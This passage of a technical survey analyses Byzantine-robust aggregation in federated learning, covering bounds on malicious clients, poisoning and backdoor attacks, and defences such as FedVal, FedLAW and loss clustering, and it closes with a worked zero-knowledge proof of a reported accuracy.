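*Fixing by Mixing* reduces such differences by replacing each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest neighbours (counting itself) before applying a rule such as Krum. With Krum, this brings $\kappa$ to within a constant factor of the lower limit, but the constant is large, and the proved value improves only if fewer than about 10% of clients are Byzantine. Bucketing, another method, first averages the updates in small random groups. Wang and colleagues point out that with groups of two, the limit on malicious clients can fall from a half to a quarter, because five attackers among 20 clients could spoil five of the ten groups.

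Training for longer does not remove the error. Let $G^2$ be an upper bound on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, so that more heterogeneous data mean a larger $G$. Chen and colleagues prove that for any robust rule there are training problems in which the model never reaches a minimum, and the squared length of its gradient, averaged over many rounds, is at least $\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$. This is the lower limit on $\kappa$ multiplied by $G^2$. With identical data, $G$ is zero and this error disappears. For a rule with a given $\kappa$, they also prove an upper bound of $90\kappa G^2$ after many rounds. This bound is too loose to predict the accuracy of a real model, but it shrinks with both $\kappa$ and $G$.

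A small example from Wang and colleagues shows the effect of a large malicious minority. Ten honest updates lie around (0, 0) and nine malicious ones around (10, 10). Centred clipping, a rule that shortens the distance of far-off updates, settles on a point away from the honest average even if it starts there, because the nine malicious updates still add up in the same direction after they are shortened. Wang and colleagues' own rule ignores updates beyond a threshold and converges to the honest average. However, it would also ignore an honest client whose data put it beyond the threshold.

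### Misjudging the number of attackers

Krum and the trimmed mean need a value for $f$, which the server can only estimate. Chen and colleagues call the estimate $\hat{f}$ and show that overestimating $f$ has very different consequences from underestimating it.

If the estimate is too low, the rule can fail completely. Suppose A, B, D and E send 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 again, and two attackers send −400. A trimmed mean with $\hat{f} = 1$ drops one −400 and the 0.8, and the average of the rest is about −100. With $\hat{f} = 2$, it drops both −400s, the 0.7 and the 0.8, and the average is 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that some robust rules can make training diverge from any starting point if the estimate is too low.

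If the estimate is too high, the rule still works but discards more honest information than it needs to. The lower limit on $\kappa$ becomes

$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat{f}}{n-f-\hat{f}}$$

With ten clients and no attackers, it is 0.11 for $\hat{f} = 1$ and 0.67 for $\hat{f} = 4$.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The table shows the global model's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would achieve 10%.

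| Estimate $\hat{f}$ | No attackers, very heterogeneous data | No attackers, mildly heterogeneous data | Four attackers, very heterogeneous data | Four attackers, mildly heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Missing one attacker out of four led to a loss of 43 points on very heterogeneous data and 50 on mildly heterogeneous data. Preparing for seven attackers when there were none led to a loss of 22 points on the very heterogeneous data but about two on the mildly heterogeneous data. A server that is unsure should therefore overestimate the number of attackers, especially if its clients have similar data.

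With $\hat{f} = 4$ and very heterogeneous data, the model was more accurate with four attackers than with none. This is probably because the trimmed mean discarded the extreme values in the attackers' random noise, whereas without attackers it discarded only honest values. An attacker who sends less obvious updates might do more damage, so the experiment is better evidence of how much accuracy caution sacrifices than of how well it protects the model.

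The median needs no estimate of the number of dishonest clients, but it lowers accuracy as much as the highest estimate does. With 16 clients, dropping seven values at each end leaves the middle two, whose average is the median, so the last row of the table also gives the median's accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that their rule remains robust even if the server always assumes that about half of the clients are malicious. Their result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' lower limit, which applies to every rule that tolerates that many attackers.

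Blacklisting changes both $n$ and $f$, so the server has to revise its estimate after every ban. With ten clients, three of them malicious, Krum's condition holds, since 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 is less than 10. If the attackers get two honest clients banned with false reports, $n$ falls to 8 and the guarantee no longer applies.

### The rules against realistic attacks

In *BackFed*'s experiments, attackers controlled 10% of the clients, far below any of these limits, and several robust rules still failed. On CIFAR-10, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, and the attackers planted a backdoor over 300 rounds. With a fixed trigger pattern, the backdoor worked on 58% of the chosen inputs under plain averaging, 60% under the median and 83% under the trimmed mean, but only 5% under Krum. When the attackers acted in a single round and enlarged their updates, the trimmed mean reduced the success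 rate from 99% to 1%, while Krum reduced it only to 76%. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all failed completely against the strongest attack, which adapts its trigger to the model.

These failures probably occur because the theorems do not cover backdoors. The theorems guarantee that the combined update stays near the honest average, but a backdoor may need only a small change to the model. Chen and colleagues explicitly limit their analysis to attacks on general performance. Bad luck in choosing clients cannot explain the failures, because with ten malicious clients among 100, at least half of a group of ten would be malicious in only about 0.07% of rounds.

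Even against such attacks, however, the guarantees can give little protection in practice. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) presents PoisonedFL, an attack that uses fake clients. It broke eight defences in tests on five datasets, although the attacker knew neither the defence nor any honest client's data. Xie and colleagues argue that robust rules can fail despite their proofs because the assumptions about clients' data often do not hold, and because limiting how far the model's parameters move does not limit how many more mistakes the model makes.

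*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) studies malicious clients coordinated by a central attacker who knows which defence the server uses. In its experiments, the attack reduced the global model's accuracy from over 90% to below 10% despite several existing defences. The paper also proposes a defence that compares each client's updates with that client's earlier ones. It reports that this defence identified the malicious clients and restored accuracy to over 90% within a few rounds. Because the same team designed both the attack and the defence, independent tests would be more convincing.

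### Untrusted servers and the one-third limit

So far we have assumed that the server is honest. If the clients do not want to rely on one operator, they can run several copies of the server, called replicas, and accept a result only if enough of them confirm it. The usual requirement is then stricter, with $n \ge 3f + 1$ replicas needed to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why a system of $n$ replicas can tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones only if $n > 3f$. Messages on a network like the internet can take arbitrarily long, so nobody can tell a slow replica from one that refuses to answer. Up to $f$ replicas may never answer, so the system has to proceed after $n - f$ replies. But the silent replicas may be honest and slow, in which case all $f$ Byzantine ones are among those that replied. The honest replies, at least $n - 2f$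 of them, must outnumber the $f$ Byzantine ones, so $n - 2f > f$, or $n > 3f$.

The overlap of quorums leads to the same number. A quorum here is a group of replicas large enough to confirm a result. Two quorums of $q$ replicas each have at least $2q - n$ members in common. If this overlap has at least $f + 1$ members, at least one of them is honest and will not confirm two conflicting results. Since the system cannot wait for more than $n - f$ replies, the largest usable quorum is $q = n - f$, and the condition becomes

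$$2(n-f) - n \ge f + 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 3f+1$$

With four replicas, one of them Byzantine, a quorum has three members, and any two quorums share at least two. With only three replicas, a quorum has two members. If replica 2 is Byzantine, it could then confirm one global model with replica 1 and a different one with replica 3.

A single trusted server avoids this problem because it makes the decision alone. If it also sets a deadline and treats a missing update as zero, as Blanchard and colleagues assume, it doesn't have to keep waiting for late updates. It then needs only an honest majority of clients, the same condition as BaFFLe's vote with perfect validators. But if the server goes ahead after the first $n - f$ updates, the one-third limit applies again. With ten clients, four of them malicious, it would wait for six updates, and four of those could be malicious.

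*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) uses both limits in one system. It requires $n \ge 2f + 1$ for the clients and $n \ge 3f + 1$ for the servers, so three of seven clients may be Byzantine but only one of four servers. The server limit is stricter because each client saves communication by fetching the model from one server at a time and checking whether it is plausible, and this check needs more honest servers. Message delays are not the cause, since messages in this system arrive within a known time. According to the paper, a simple majority of honest servers would be enough if clients contacted every server in every round.

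Replication makes the servers agree on what a client sent, but it doesn't check whether the information is true. In Castro and Liskov's example, a client writes garbage to a shared file and every honest replica stores it. Similarly, if a client falsely claims an accuracy of 85%, four replicated servers will all record 85%. Castro and Liskov's remedy is to revoke the client's access. Replication ensures that all honest servers apply the ban consistently, but someone first has to discover that the client lied.

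### Two clients that both report 85%

Suppose a client tests its model on its private data, gets 85% right and reports 85%. In a second case, the client's model gets only 50% right, but it still reports 85%. If all other clients behave the same in both cases, the server receives identical reports, so any rule based only on those reports must treat the client the same way. For example, a rule that bans the client with a probability of 30% when it lies also bans it with a probability of 30% when it tells the truth.

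This argument is similar to the one for the one-half limit, but its result is much worse for the server. An honest majority protects an average or a vote because many clients provide evidence about the same thing, but nobody else can provide evidence about this client's accuracy on its own data. The argument therefore applies equally to one liar among three clients and one among 1,000.

A median of the reports still protects the server's estimate of overall accuracy from a minority of liars, but it does not identify them, so the liars in the AADD calculation went undetected.

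The argument assumes that an honest client could have reported the same figure. A client that claims 100% on a task where nobody else exceeds 70% is suspicious, and one that claims exactly 85% on 25 test examples has made a mistake or invented the number, because 21 correct answers would be 84% and 22 would be 88%. A dishonest client can avoid these checks by choosing a figure that an honest client might plausibly have sent.

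To tell the two cases apart, the server needs evidence that differs between them. It usually has the client's update, which may be far from all the others or, for a lazy client, may be zero. The server can act on the update whatever the client reports, and Parsa and colleagues' method, for example, uses both losses and gradients. But the update does not show how well the model performs on data the server has never seen. A malicious client can also send an update that an honest client with other data might have sent. In Chen and colleagues' proof that some error always remains, the Byzantine clients train exactly as instructed, so the server could not identify them by inspecting their updates.

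Comparing a client's reports across rounds gives the server limited help, because a series of reports is in effect one longer report, and the same argument applies to it. A client that claims 85% accuracy in every round while the global model improves may attract attention, but it can avoid this by using the saved labels that defeat AntiFLipper. A history of updates is better evidence because the server observes the updates itself, but results for this approach are mixed. Shaaban and colleagues report success, but in *BackFed*'s tests on CIFAR-10, one such detector, FLDetector, found only 20% of the malicious updates, and 60% of the updates it flagged were honest. Each client took part in only about one round in ten, which may have left the detector with too little history.

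The server can break the tie most directly by testing the client's model on shared test data. Suppose the model is 50% accurate on the server's own labelled examples. If all clients have similar data, the claim of 85% is hard to believe, because a model with a true accuracy of 50% would have to score seven standard errors above its expected result to reach 85% on 100 private test examples. With heterogeneous data, however, a model can really score 85% on one hospital's patients and 50% on everyone else's, so the gap alone does not prove that the client lied.

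## Checking reports against evidence the server holds

A server that tests a client's model itself can ignore the reported accuracy, so it does not need to know whether the client lied. AADD works this way, but its margin comes from a curve fitted to one set of experiments. Other methods compare the clients' losses within each round. A server without labelled data can still check whether a client's reported loss is consistent with the gradient the client sent, or keep a record of the client's updates over many rounds.

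### Splitting clients into two groups by loss

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server computes each model's average loss on a trusted dataset and divides the clients into two groups using 2-means clustering. It takes the lowest and highest losses as starting points and assigns every other client to the nearer one. It then averages the models in the low-loss group with equal weight and drops the others for that round. The server does not have to estimate how many clients are malicious.

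A simplified version, in which the server keeps only the single best model, shows why this can work even if most clients are malicious. Let $f_S$ be a model's loss on the trusted data and $f$ its true loss on all data of that kind, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. The model with the lowest $f_S$ is at least as good on the trusted data as every honest client's model, so it is also at least as good as the honest clients' average. Going from true loss to trusted loss and back costs at most $\delta$ each way, so

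$$f(x_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} f(x^{i}) + 2\delta$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the new global model, $H$ is the set of honest clients and $x^i$ is client $i$'s model. No malicious model appears on the right side, and a single honest client is enough. The one-half limit does not apply because the server has information besides the updates.

The full method averages a whole group of models, some of which may be malicious. Even the average of several good neural networks can be worse than any of them. Kritharakis and colleagues state bounds for the whole training process but leave out the proofs. They also put $\delta$ on the order of $1/M$ for $M$ trusted examples, which looks too optimistic because the error of an average over $M$ random examples normally shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$.

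In the experiments, all ten clients had similar data, and five of them were malicious from round 15 of 50 onwards. The table shows the global model's average accuracy in per cent. Here, Multi-Krum averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and attack | Loss clustering | Multi-Krum | Median | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
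| CIFAR-10, no attack | 67.0 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 64.9 | 65.1 | 33.2 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-10, reversed updates | 65.5 | 65.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 64.9 | 65.4 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, flipped labels | 88.7 | 43.1 | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| MNIST, flipped labels | 98.4 | 49.8 | 41.3 | 36.7 |

Loss clustering did slightly worse than Multi-Krum in two CIFAR-10 tests. Its large advantage came when clients flipped labels on the two easier datasets. Five clients that flip labels in the same way can send updates as similar to each other as those of five honest clients, so the server needs its trusted data to tell which group to trust.

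The method's 2-means clustering divides the clients into two groups even when all of them are honest, so the server always drops someone unless all losses are equal. This did little harm in the tests because clients had similar data and the remaining models could make up for the missing ones. But if the server flagged clients every time they fell in the high-loss group, it would soon ban honest ones. To use the method for blacklisting, the server would need an additional rule for when the gap between the groups is large enough to suggest an attack.

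### Scoring clients class by class

A method can also reduce a client's weight gradually. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, did this two years earlier, with a score that depends on the client's loss in each class. Viktor Valadi had also been the lead author of the AADD study. For client $d$, the score is

$$S_d = \sum_k \left[\, s_1 \cdot \max\!\left(1, \left(\frac{\bar{L}_k}{\bar{L}}\right)^{s_2}\right) \cdot \frac{\bar{L}_k - L_{k,d}}{M_k} + C s_1 \right]$$

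$L_{k,d}$ is the loss of the client's model on trusted examples of class $k$. $\bar{L}_k$ is the average of that loss over the round's clients, and $\bar{L}$ is the average over all classes. $M_k$ is the average distance of the clients' losses from $\bar{L}_k$. The paper's definition of $M_k$ mixes up clients and test examples, but this reading fits the rest of the formula. The server sets negative scores to zero and weights each update by its client's share of the total score. It does not use the clients' claimed dataset sizes.

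With $s_1$ and $C$ both set to 3, as in the experiments, a client with average losses gets 9 points per class, and a client whose loss on a class is three average distances above the average gets none for that class. The factor with the exponent $s_2$ gives difficult classes more weight. To choose $s_2$, the server tries its current value and four others (0.5 and 5 above and below it), builds a global model with each, and keeps the value whose model has the lowest loss on the trusted data.

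The factor is meant to protect honest clients with rare data. Suppose there are four clients and three classes, and only client D has examples of class 3. The other three have losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 3.0 on the three classes, and D has losses of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. Without the factor, D would score 21 and the others 29 each, and D would get 19% of the weight. With $s_2 = 3$, the factor for class 3 is about 8.3. D then scores 65 and the others about 14 each, so D gets 60% of the weight.

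This worked in an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. With most of the other methods, the global model's accuracy on those classes was near zero, but Valadi and colleagues report that the model learned them with FedVal. On FEMNIST, accuracy on lower-case letters, the least common type of character, was 53% with FedVal, compared with 32% with plain averaging.

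Part of FedVal's advantage over LFR, an older method that drops the clients with the highest losses, may come from how the two were tested. On FEMNIST, LFR used trusted data in which digits were as dominant as in the training data, while FedVal used balanced trusted data, like the final test data. A fair comparison would give both methods the same trusted data.

### FedVal with 80% malicious clients

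LFR also requires knowing how many clients to drop. Valadi and colleagues argue that no fixed number is safe, because the server picks clients at random and may get an unusually large number of attackers. They calculate this risk for rounds of 30 clients, drawn from a population that is 10% malicious, with a defence that tolerates up to 40% malicious clients per round. But their sum starts at nine malicious clients (30%), and the defence tolerates 12. Starting from 13, the risk is about 2 in a million per round, or a 6% chance of at least one such round in 25,000. A more practical reason to avoid a fixed number is that the server does not know what share of the population is malicious.

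FedVal kept training successfully when 40% and even 80% of clients sent poisoned updates, while LFR and Multi-Krum failed at 40%. The scores alone would probably not have achieved this. If 80% of clients are malicious and all score equally badly, while the honest clients all score equally well, the attackers determine most of the average score. They therefore fall below it by only 0.625 times the clients' average distance from it. If the factor for difficult classes is 1, they still receive 63% of the weight. With the same factor and equal scores within each group, the formula reduces the attackers' weight to zero only if they make up at most a sixth of the clients.

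The choice of $s_2$ can make up for this. If the average loss on a class is 1.5 times the overall average, the factor is 3.4 at an exponent of 3, 26 at 8 and 195 at 13. The exponent can rise by 5 in every round, so the attackers' scores can soon become negative. The server raises it only if the resulting global model does better on the trusted data. FedVal therefore tolerates a malicious majority largely because it tests several candidate models, and a server could add such tests to other defences.

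### Objections to a trusted dataset

The server may have no suitable data of its own, but Valadi and colleagues argue that it needs very little. In their tests on CIFAR-10, one labelled image per class was enough to stop attacks on general accuracy, and about 7.5 per class stopped an attack on a single class. They recommend ten per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. A consortium of hospitals could probably agree on 100 images. However, the result supports filtering more than blacklisting, because their method, FedVal, can correct a mistaken score in the next round, while a server that bans clients needs more evidence.

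Kritharakis and colleagues suggest that an honest client could act as the server and use its own data. The members would then have to know in advance which client is honest. In their experiments, the trusted examples came from each dataset's official test set, with about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. They leave heterogeneous data for future work, so their results do not show how the method would treat a hospital with unusual patients. If each model is scored by a single overall loss, the hospital's model could fall into the high-loss group in every round.

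FedVal handles rare classes better, but only if the server's trusted data contain them. If the server has no examples of a rare disease, a hospital that contributes the only cases gets no credit for them, and its update may get less weight because it does slightly worse on common diseases. The people who select the trusted data therefore also determine which clients look useful.

Backdoors are harder to detect. In FedVal's backdoor test, malicious clients relabelled pictures of horses as deer. FedVal and LFR both gave almost full protection when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious. But this attack affects ordinary horses, which the trusted data included. Neither paper tests a backdoor with a rare trigger, such as the racing stripes. FedVal's bonus for rare classes could help such an attacker. If client D in the example above were malicious, it could earn its 60% of the weight with genuine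 examples of class 3 and add a backdoor to the same model.

Colluding clients can exploit the comparison with the average. Suppose eight honest clients have a loss of 0.5 on some class and a moderately poisoned model has a loss of 1.5. FedVal gives the poisoned model a score below zero for this class. If an accomplice also sends a ruined model with a loss of 16 (a probability of about one in ten million for the correct label), the average rises to 2.15 and the moderately poisoned model becomes better than average. If this class decided the weights and its factor were 1, the poisoned model would get 10% of the weight, almost as much as an honest one. 2-means clustering also fails here. It groups the moderately poisoned model with the honest ones, because 1.5 is much closer to 0.5 than to 16.

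Valadi and colleagues mention this danger but consider it mostly irrelevant for classification because they regard the loss as limited. The usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, although some software imposes one. In the example, even a limit of 16 would be too high. The server could cap each loss at a much lower value or use the median instead of the average. Blacklisting also helps, because the accomplice is easy to identify and the attacker would have to replace it after each ban.

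Both methods also require the server to see every client's model, which secure aggregation prevents. Valadi and colleagues tested FedVal with differential privacy, which limits the length of each update and adds random noise to make the update less revealing. FedVal still outperformed the other defences on FEMNIST when 10% of clients were malicious. However, the test did not measure how much privacy this provided, and the server still received each update separately. Protected hardware like CrowdGuard's could run the tests without showing the models to the server's operator.

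### Weighing a reported loss against the gradient

Without trusted data, the server has to rely on the losses that clients report. It can still ask whether a client with a low reported loss also sends a useful gradient. FedLAW, the method in which Parsa and colleagues let the server learn a weight for each client, does this in two exchanges. Each client $i$ first sends its gradient $g_i$, and then its loss $\ell_i$ and a new gradient, both computed on the trial version of the global model. The server ranks the clients by a raw weight, which it computes from these figures and the client's current weight $w_i$:

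$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta\,\langle g_i, F\rangle - \beta\,\ell_i$$

$F$ is the weighted average of the new gradients, $\alpha$ is the step size for training the model, and $\beta$ is the step size for updating the weights. The inner product $\langle g_i, F\rangle$ is positive if the client's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the average, and negative if it points the opposite way.

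The formula multiplies the reported loss by $-\beta$, so a client that lowers its reported loss by $\Delta$ raises its raw weight by $\beta\Delta$. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and the client lowers its reported loss by 0.5, its raw weight rises by 0.005. With 200 clients, this increase equals the client's starting weight.

A bad gradient works against this gain. Suppose all honest clients send the same gradient $g$, and malicious clients, which hold a share $m$ of the total weight, send $-g$. The average is then $(1-2m)\,g$. If all clients have the same true loss and equal weights, a malicious client's raw weight differs from an honest one's by

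$$\beta\left[\Delta - 2\alpha(1-2m)\,\|g\|^2\right]$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $m = 0.4$ and a gradient of length 1, the penalty inside the brackets is 0.04. The attackers end up worse off if they understate their losses by 0.03 and better off if they understate them by 0.05. Changing $\beta$ doesn't affect which side benefits, because it multiplies both terms.

Parsa and colleagues compared FedLAW with a version that adjusts the weights using only the reported losses. Both versions eventually suppressed the malicious clients, but FedLAW was faster, especially when the clients reversed their gradients. A client that does this can train on clean data and have a normal loss, so the loss alone gives little sign of the attack.

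They also argue that a successful lie is temporary, because a bad client that gains weight influences the average more, which makes its misalignment more obvious. In the example, the opposite happens. If the attackers' share of the weight rises from 40% to 45%, the average gradient becomes shorter and the penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.02. If their share falls to 30%, the penalty rises to 0.08. Attackers who tell a small lie therefore lose weight faster and faster, while a larger lie can become easier to sustain. The cap on each client's weight limits a single attacker but not a large group. If the server expects 80 of 200 clients to be malicious and caps each weight at 1/120, the 80 could still hold two thirds of the total.

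The penalty also depends on the square of the gradient's length. As the model improves and gradients become shorter, a client can cancel the penalty with a smaller lie.

### FedLAW's test with false losses

In the paper's supplement, Parsa and colleagues tested forged reports directly. They simulated 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, on MNIST with very heterogeneous data. The malicious clients reversed their gradients and added a little random noise. Instead of their true losses, they reported the honest clients' average loss, or a figure 0.1, 0.3 or 1 standard deviation below it.

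Averaged over five runs, the malicious clients' average weight started at 0.005 and fell to nearly zero by about round 22 when they reported the honest clients' average loss, or by about round 28 when they reported 0.3 or 1 standard deviation less. FedLAW can therefore suppress clients that send reversed gradients even if they understate their losses, at least when the lies are this small.

Even the clients that lied most in the false-loss test may have understated their losses by only about 0.05, although typical training losses are around 1. This estimate comes from a separate experiment on MNIST, also with 40% of clients malicious and equally heterogeneous data, in which the honest clients' losses differed from their mean by about 0.04 on average. If the losses were roughly bell-shaped, that corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.05.

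Parsa and colleagues did not test larger lies because they expect the server to filter them out beforehand. They suggest a simple check for losses that are unusually far below the others, and write that it would easily catch losses 1.5 to 2 standard deviations below the honest mean. But the server does not know which clients are honest, so it can only calculate the mean and standard deviation of all the reports. If a share $p$ of the clients all report the same very low loss, they lower the mean and increase the standard deviation. However large the lie, they can never be more than

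$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations below the mean. For $p = 0.4$, this is 1.22, so a filter with a limit of 1.5 would miss all of them, even if they reported a loss of zero. If only 10% of clients lied, the maximum would be 3, and the filter could work.

The other check they suggest uses the median and the median distance from it, which extreme values affect less, but false reports from 40% of the clients can still distort both. If the honest losses are bell-shaped and the filter's limit equals two standard deviations, the filter misses the liars unless they report a loss more than about 6.7 honest standard deviations below the honest mean. Neither the experiment nor the proposed filters therefore cover a wide range of lies, which extends from 0.05 to about 0.33 when the standard deviation is 0.05.

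The test also used gradients that point almost exactly the wrong way, which are the easiest kind to detect. Results for the LIE attack, which keeps gradients close to the honest average, suggest that such attackers can do much damage, although Parsa and colleagues argue that they cannot. On CIFAR-10 with moderately heterogeneous data, FedLAW's accuracy was 74.2% when 10% of clients used the attack and 41.6% when 40% did, slightly below the 44.7% that plain averaging reached at 40%. These attackers apparently did not also forge their losses.

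Parsa and colleagues' method can also miss attacks that start late. To save communication, they normally adjust the weights only in the first 20 rounds and then keep them fixed, assuming that attacks start early. A client could behave well for 20 rounds, receive a normal weight and start poisoning in round 21. They note that the server can keep adjusting the weights, with extra overhead. It evidently did so in the false-loss test, since the malicious clients' weights reached zero only after round 20.

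FedLAW can set a client's weight to zero without banning it, and its error rates suggest that the server should not turn every zero into a ban. In one test on MNIST with very heterogeneous data, 20 of 200 clients reversed their gradients. FedLAW identified 86% of them, and 71% of the clients it identified were malicious, so it caught about 17 attackers and 7 honest clients. It did better against backdoors, where it found every malicious client and at least 90% of its detections were correct. But a client with backdoor examples in its data has a high loss on a clean model, and it could hide this by reporting a lower loss.

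### Keeping a record of each client's updates

The server can reduce the effect of single mistakes by collecting evidence over many rounds before it bans a client. Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) proposed an early system of this kind in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*. Their server discards bad updates in each round, estimates how likely each client is to send good ones, and blocks clients that it considers unreliable. It does not use the clients' own reports to judge them.

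A simple version of such an estimate counts a client's good rounds $g$ and bad rounds $b$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

The estimate for a new client starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/6 after four bad rounds and no good ones. If every value of the true probability was equally likely at the start, there is now a 96.9% chance that the client sends good updates less than half of the time. A server that requires 95% certainty would block the client at this point, but not after three bad rounds, when the chance is only 93.75%.

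A client that first builds up a good reputation over ten good rounds could then send 19 bad updates before the server reached 95% certainty. The server would never block a client that alternates between good and bad updates, because its certainty would stay close to 50%. The server can give recent rounds more weight so that a good early record doesn't protect a client for long, but the client's bad rounds then also count for less sooner.

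The record is only as reliable as the verdicts in it. If the server judges updates by their similarity to the average, a long record protects an honest hospital with unusual patients no better than the three-flag rule does. Verdicts from FedVal's class-by-class tests would be fairer to such a hospital if the trusted data included its patients' diseases.

Malicious clients can also manipulate scores that the server calculates itself. *ACE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on methods that estimate how much each client contributes to the global model. A client with poor data alters the parameters it submits so that the server overrates its contribution, without the client having to send a false number.

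For example, if the server rewards similarity to the average update, a client with no data could send back the direction the global model moved in the previous round. Successive updates often point in similar directions, so the copy might score better than an honest client's update from unusual data. A server that checks only for exact copies of the old model would not detect this. Testing the resulting model on trusted data would show whether it had improved, but a small improvement would not prove that the client had trained on any data.

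### Which lies each method can handle

The methods differ in which lies they make useless and which they merely make less effective.

| What the client does | Server tests the model | FedLAW | Record of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a high accuracy or low loss for a bad model | The claim has no effect | Small lies fail if the gradient is clearly wrong | The claim has no effect |
| Claims too many training examples | No effect in FedVal or loss clustering | No effect | Depends on how the server weights updates |
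| Flips labels and reports a true accuracy on them | Detectable if the trusted data include the affected classes | A high loss on the trial model and a wrong gradient count against it | Detectable if the updates look unusual |
| Adds a backdoor with a rare trigger | Usually missed | Detectable only if the loss or gradient reveals it | Missed if the updates look normal |
| Poisons only some rounds | Can filter the bad rounds | May react too late | May never lead to a ban |

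For a server with even a small trusted dataset, the best protection against a forged accuracy report is to test the model and ignore the report. FedLAW is an alternative for servers without such data, but it tolerates false losses only up to a limit, which its experiments do not establish. With any of these methods, the server excludes a client for a bad model or bad updates. To ban a client for forgery, the server would need proof of how the client arrived at the reported number.

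## Proving that a reported accuracy was computed correctly

With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show that it computed an accuracy figure correctly without revealing its model or data. It sends the server a claim and a proof, which is a short string of numbers that the server can check without repeating the calculation. If the claim is false, the client has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count more than 50 schemes that apply such proofs to machine learning. In general terms, each scheme proves that someone ran a given algorithm correctly on certain public and private inputs, but not that the private inputs are genuine.

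### A proof for four test examples

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and classifies a patient as ill if a blood reading $x$, a whole number from 0 to 15, is greater than $w$. A client has trained the model to $w = 5$ and tests it on four patients, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy:

| Reading $x$ | True label $y$ | Model's answer $b$ | Correct ($m$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
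| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The accuracy is 75%. Before proving this, the client sends the server a commitment to the model and another to the test data. A commitment hides a value but prevents the client from changing it later. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use Pedersen commitments, which have the form

$$c = v\,G + r\,H$$

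where $v$ is the secret value, $r$ is a random number, and $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group. Without $r$, the server could try all 16 possible values of $w$ and see which one gives $c$.

The public statement consists of the two commitments and the claim that the committed model gets three of the four committed examples right. The private inputs are $w$, the readings, the labels and the random numbers. The client has to show that its private inputs satisfy a public list of equations, known as a circuit:

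- The private inputs match the commitments.
- Each answer $b$ follows from $x$ and $w$. If $b = 1$, then $x - w - 1$ must not be negative, and if $b = 0$, then $w - x$ must not be negative. The client shows this by writing the number as a sum of 8, 4, 2 and 1, using each at most once. For the last patient, 9 − 5 − 1 = 3 = 2 + 1.
- For each patient, $m = 1 - (b - y)^2$.
- The four values of $m$ add up to 3.

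If the client claimed four correct answers, $m$ would have to be 1 for the second patient, but the equation gives 1 − (0 − 1)² = 0. Changing that patient's label to 0 would make the result 1, but the data would no longer match the commitment.

Most of the federated systems below use Groth16, a proof method that turns the whole list of equations into one equation between polynomials and checks it at a secret random point. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at most at $d$ points. Even with a million equations, a false claim would almost certainly fail, because there are more than $2^{250}$ possible points. Someone has to generate the secret values in advance and then destroy them, since anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. Groth16 also works only with whole numbers, so a client must first round its model's parameters.

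### ZKP-FedEval and the loss threshold

A client's loss can reveal something about its data. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a protocol in which clients prove only that their loss is below a threshold $T$. In each round, the server sends out the global model, the threshold and a new number that identifies the round. Each client computes the global model's average loss on its own data. If the loss is below $T$, the client sends a proof, and otherwise it reports a failure. The server counts the valid proofs.

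The public inputs are the threshold, the round number and a hash of the global model, which would change if anyone altered the model. Including the round number prevents clients from resending an old proof. The data and the exact loss remain private, and the client does not commit to its data.

Commey and colleagues tested the protocol with 5 to 20 clients and thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. They used MNIST and HAR, a set of smartphone sensor recordings of six activities. The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of its networks. In one of them, the MNIST network has about 29,000 parameters. These are the averages in the paper's summary:

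| Dataset | Client's time | Server's time per proof | Data sent per client | Clients with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.41–0.49 s | 0.31–0.32 s | 0.79 KiB | 100% |
| HAR | 0.12–0.13 s | 0.10 s | 0.26 KiB | 33% |

Commey and colleagues attribute the shorter client times on HAR largely to a simpler network. However, Groth16 proofs have a fixed size, yet the average proof size is 0.26 KiB on HAR, a third of the 0.79 KiB on MNIST. Only a third of the HAR clients sent a valid proof, so the averages probably include the others as zeros, which would mean that a single HAR proof takes about as long to generate as an MNIST one.

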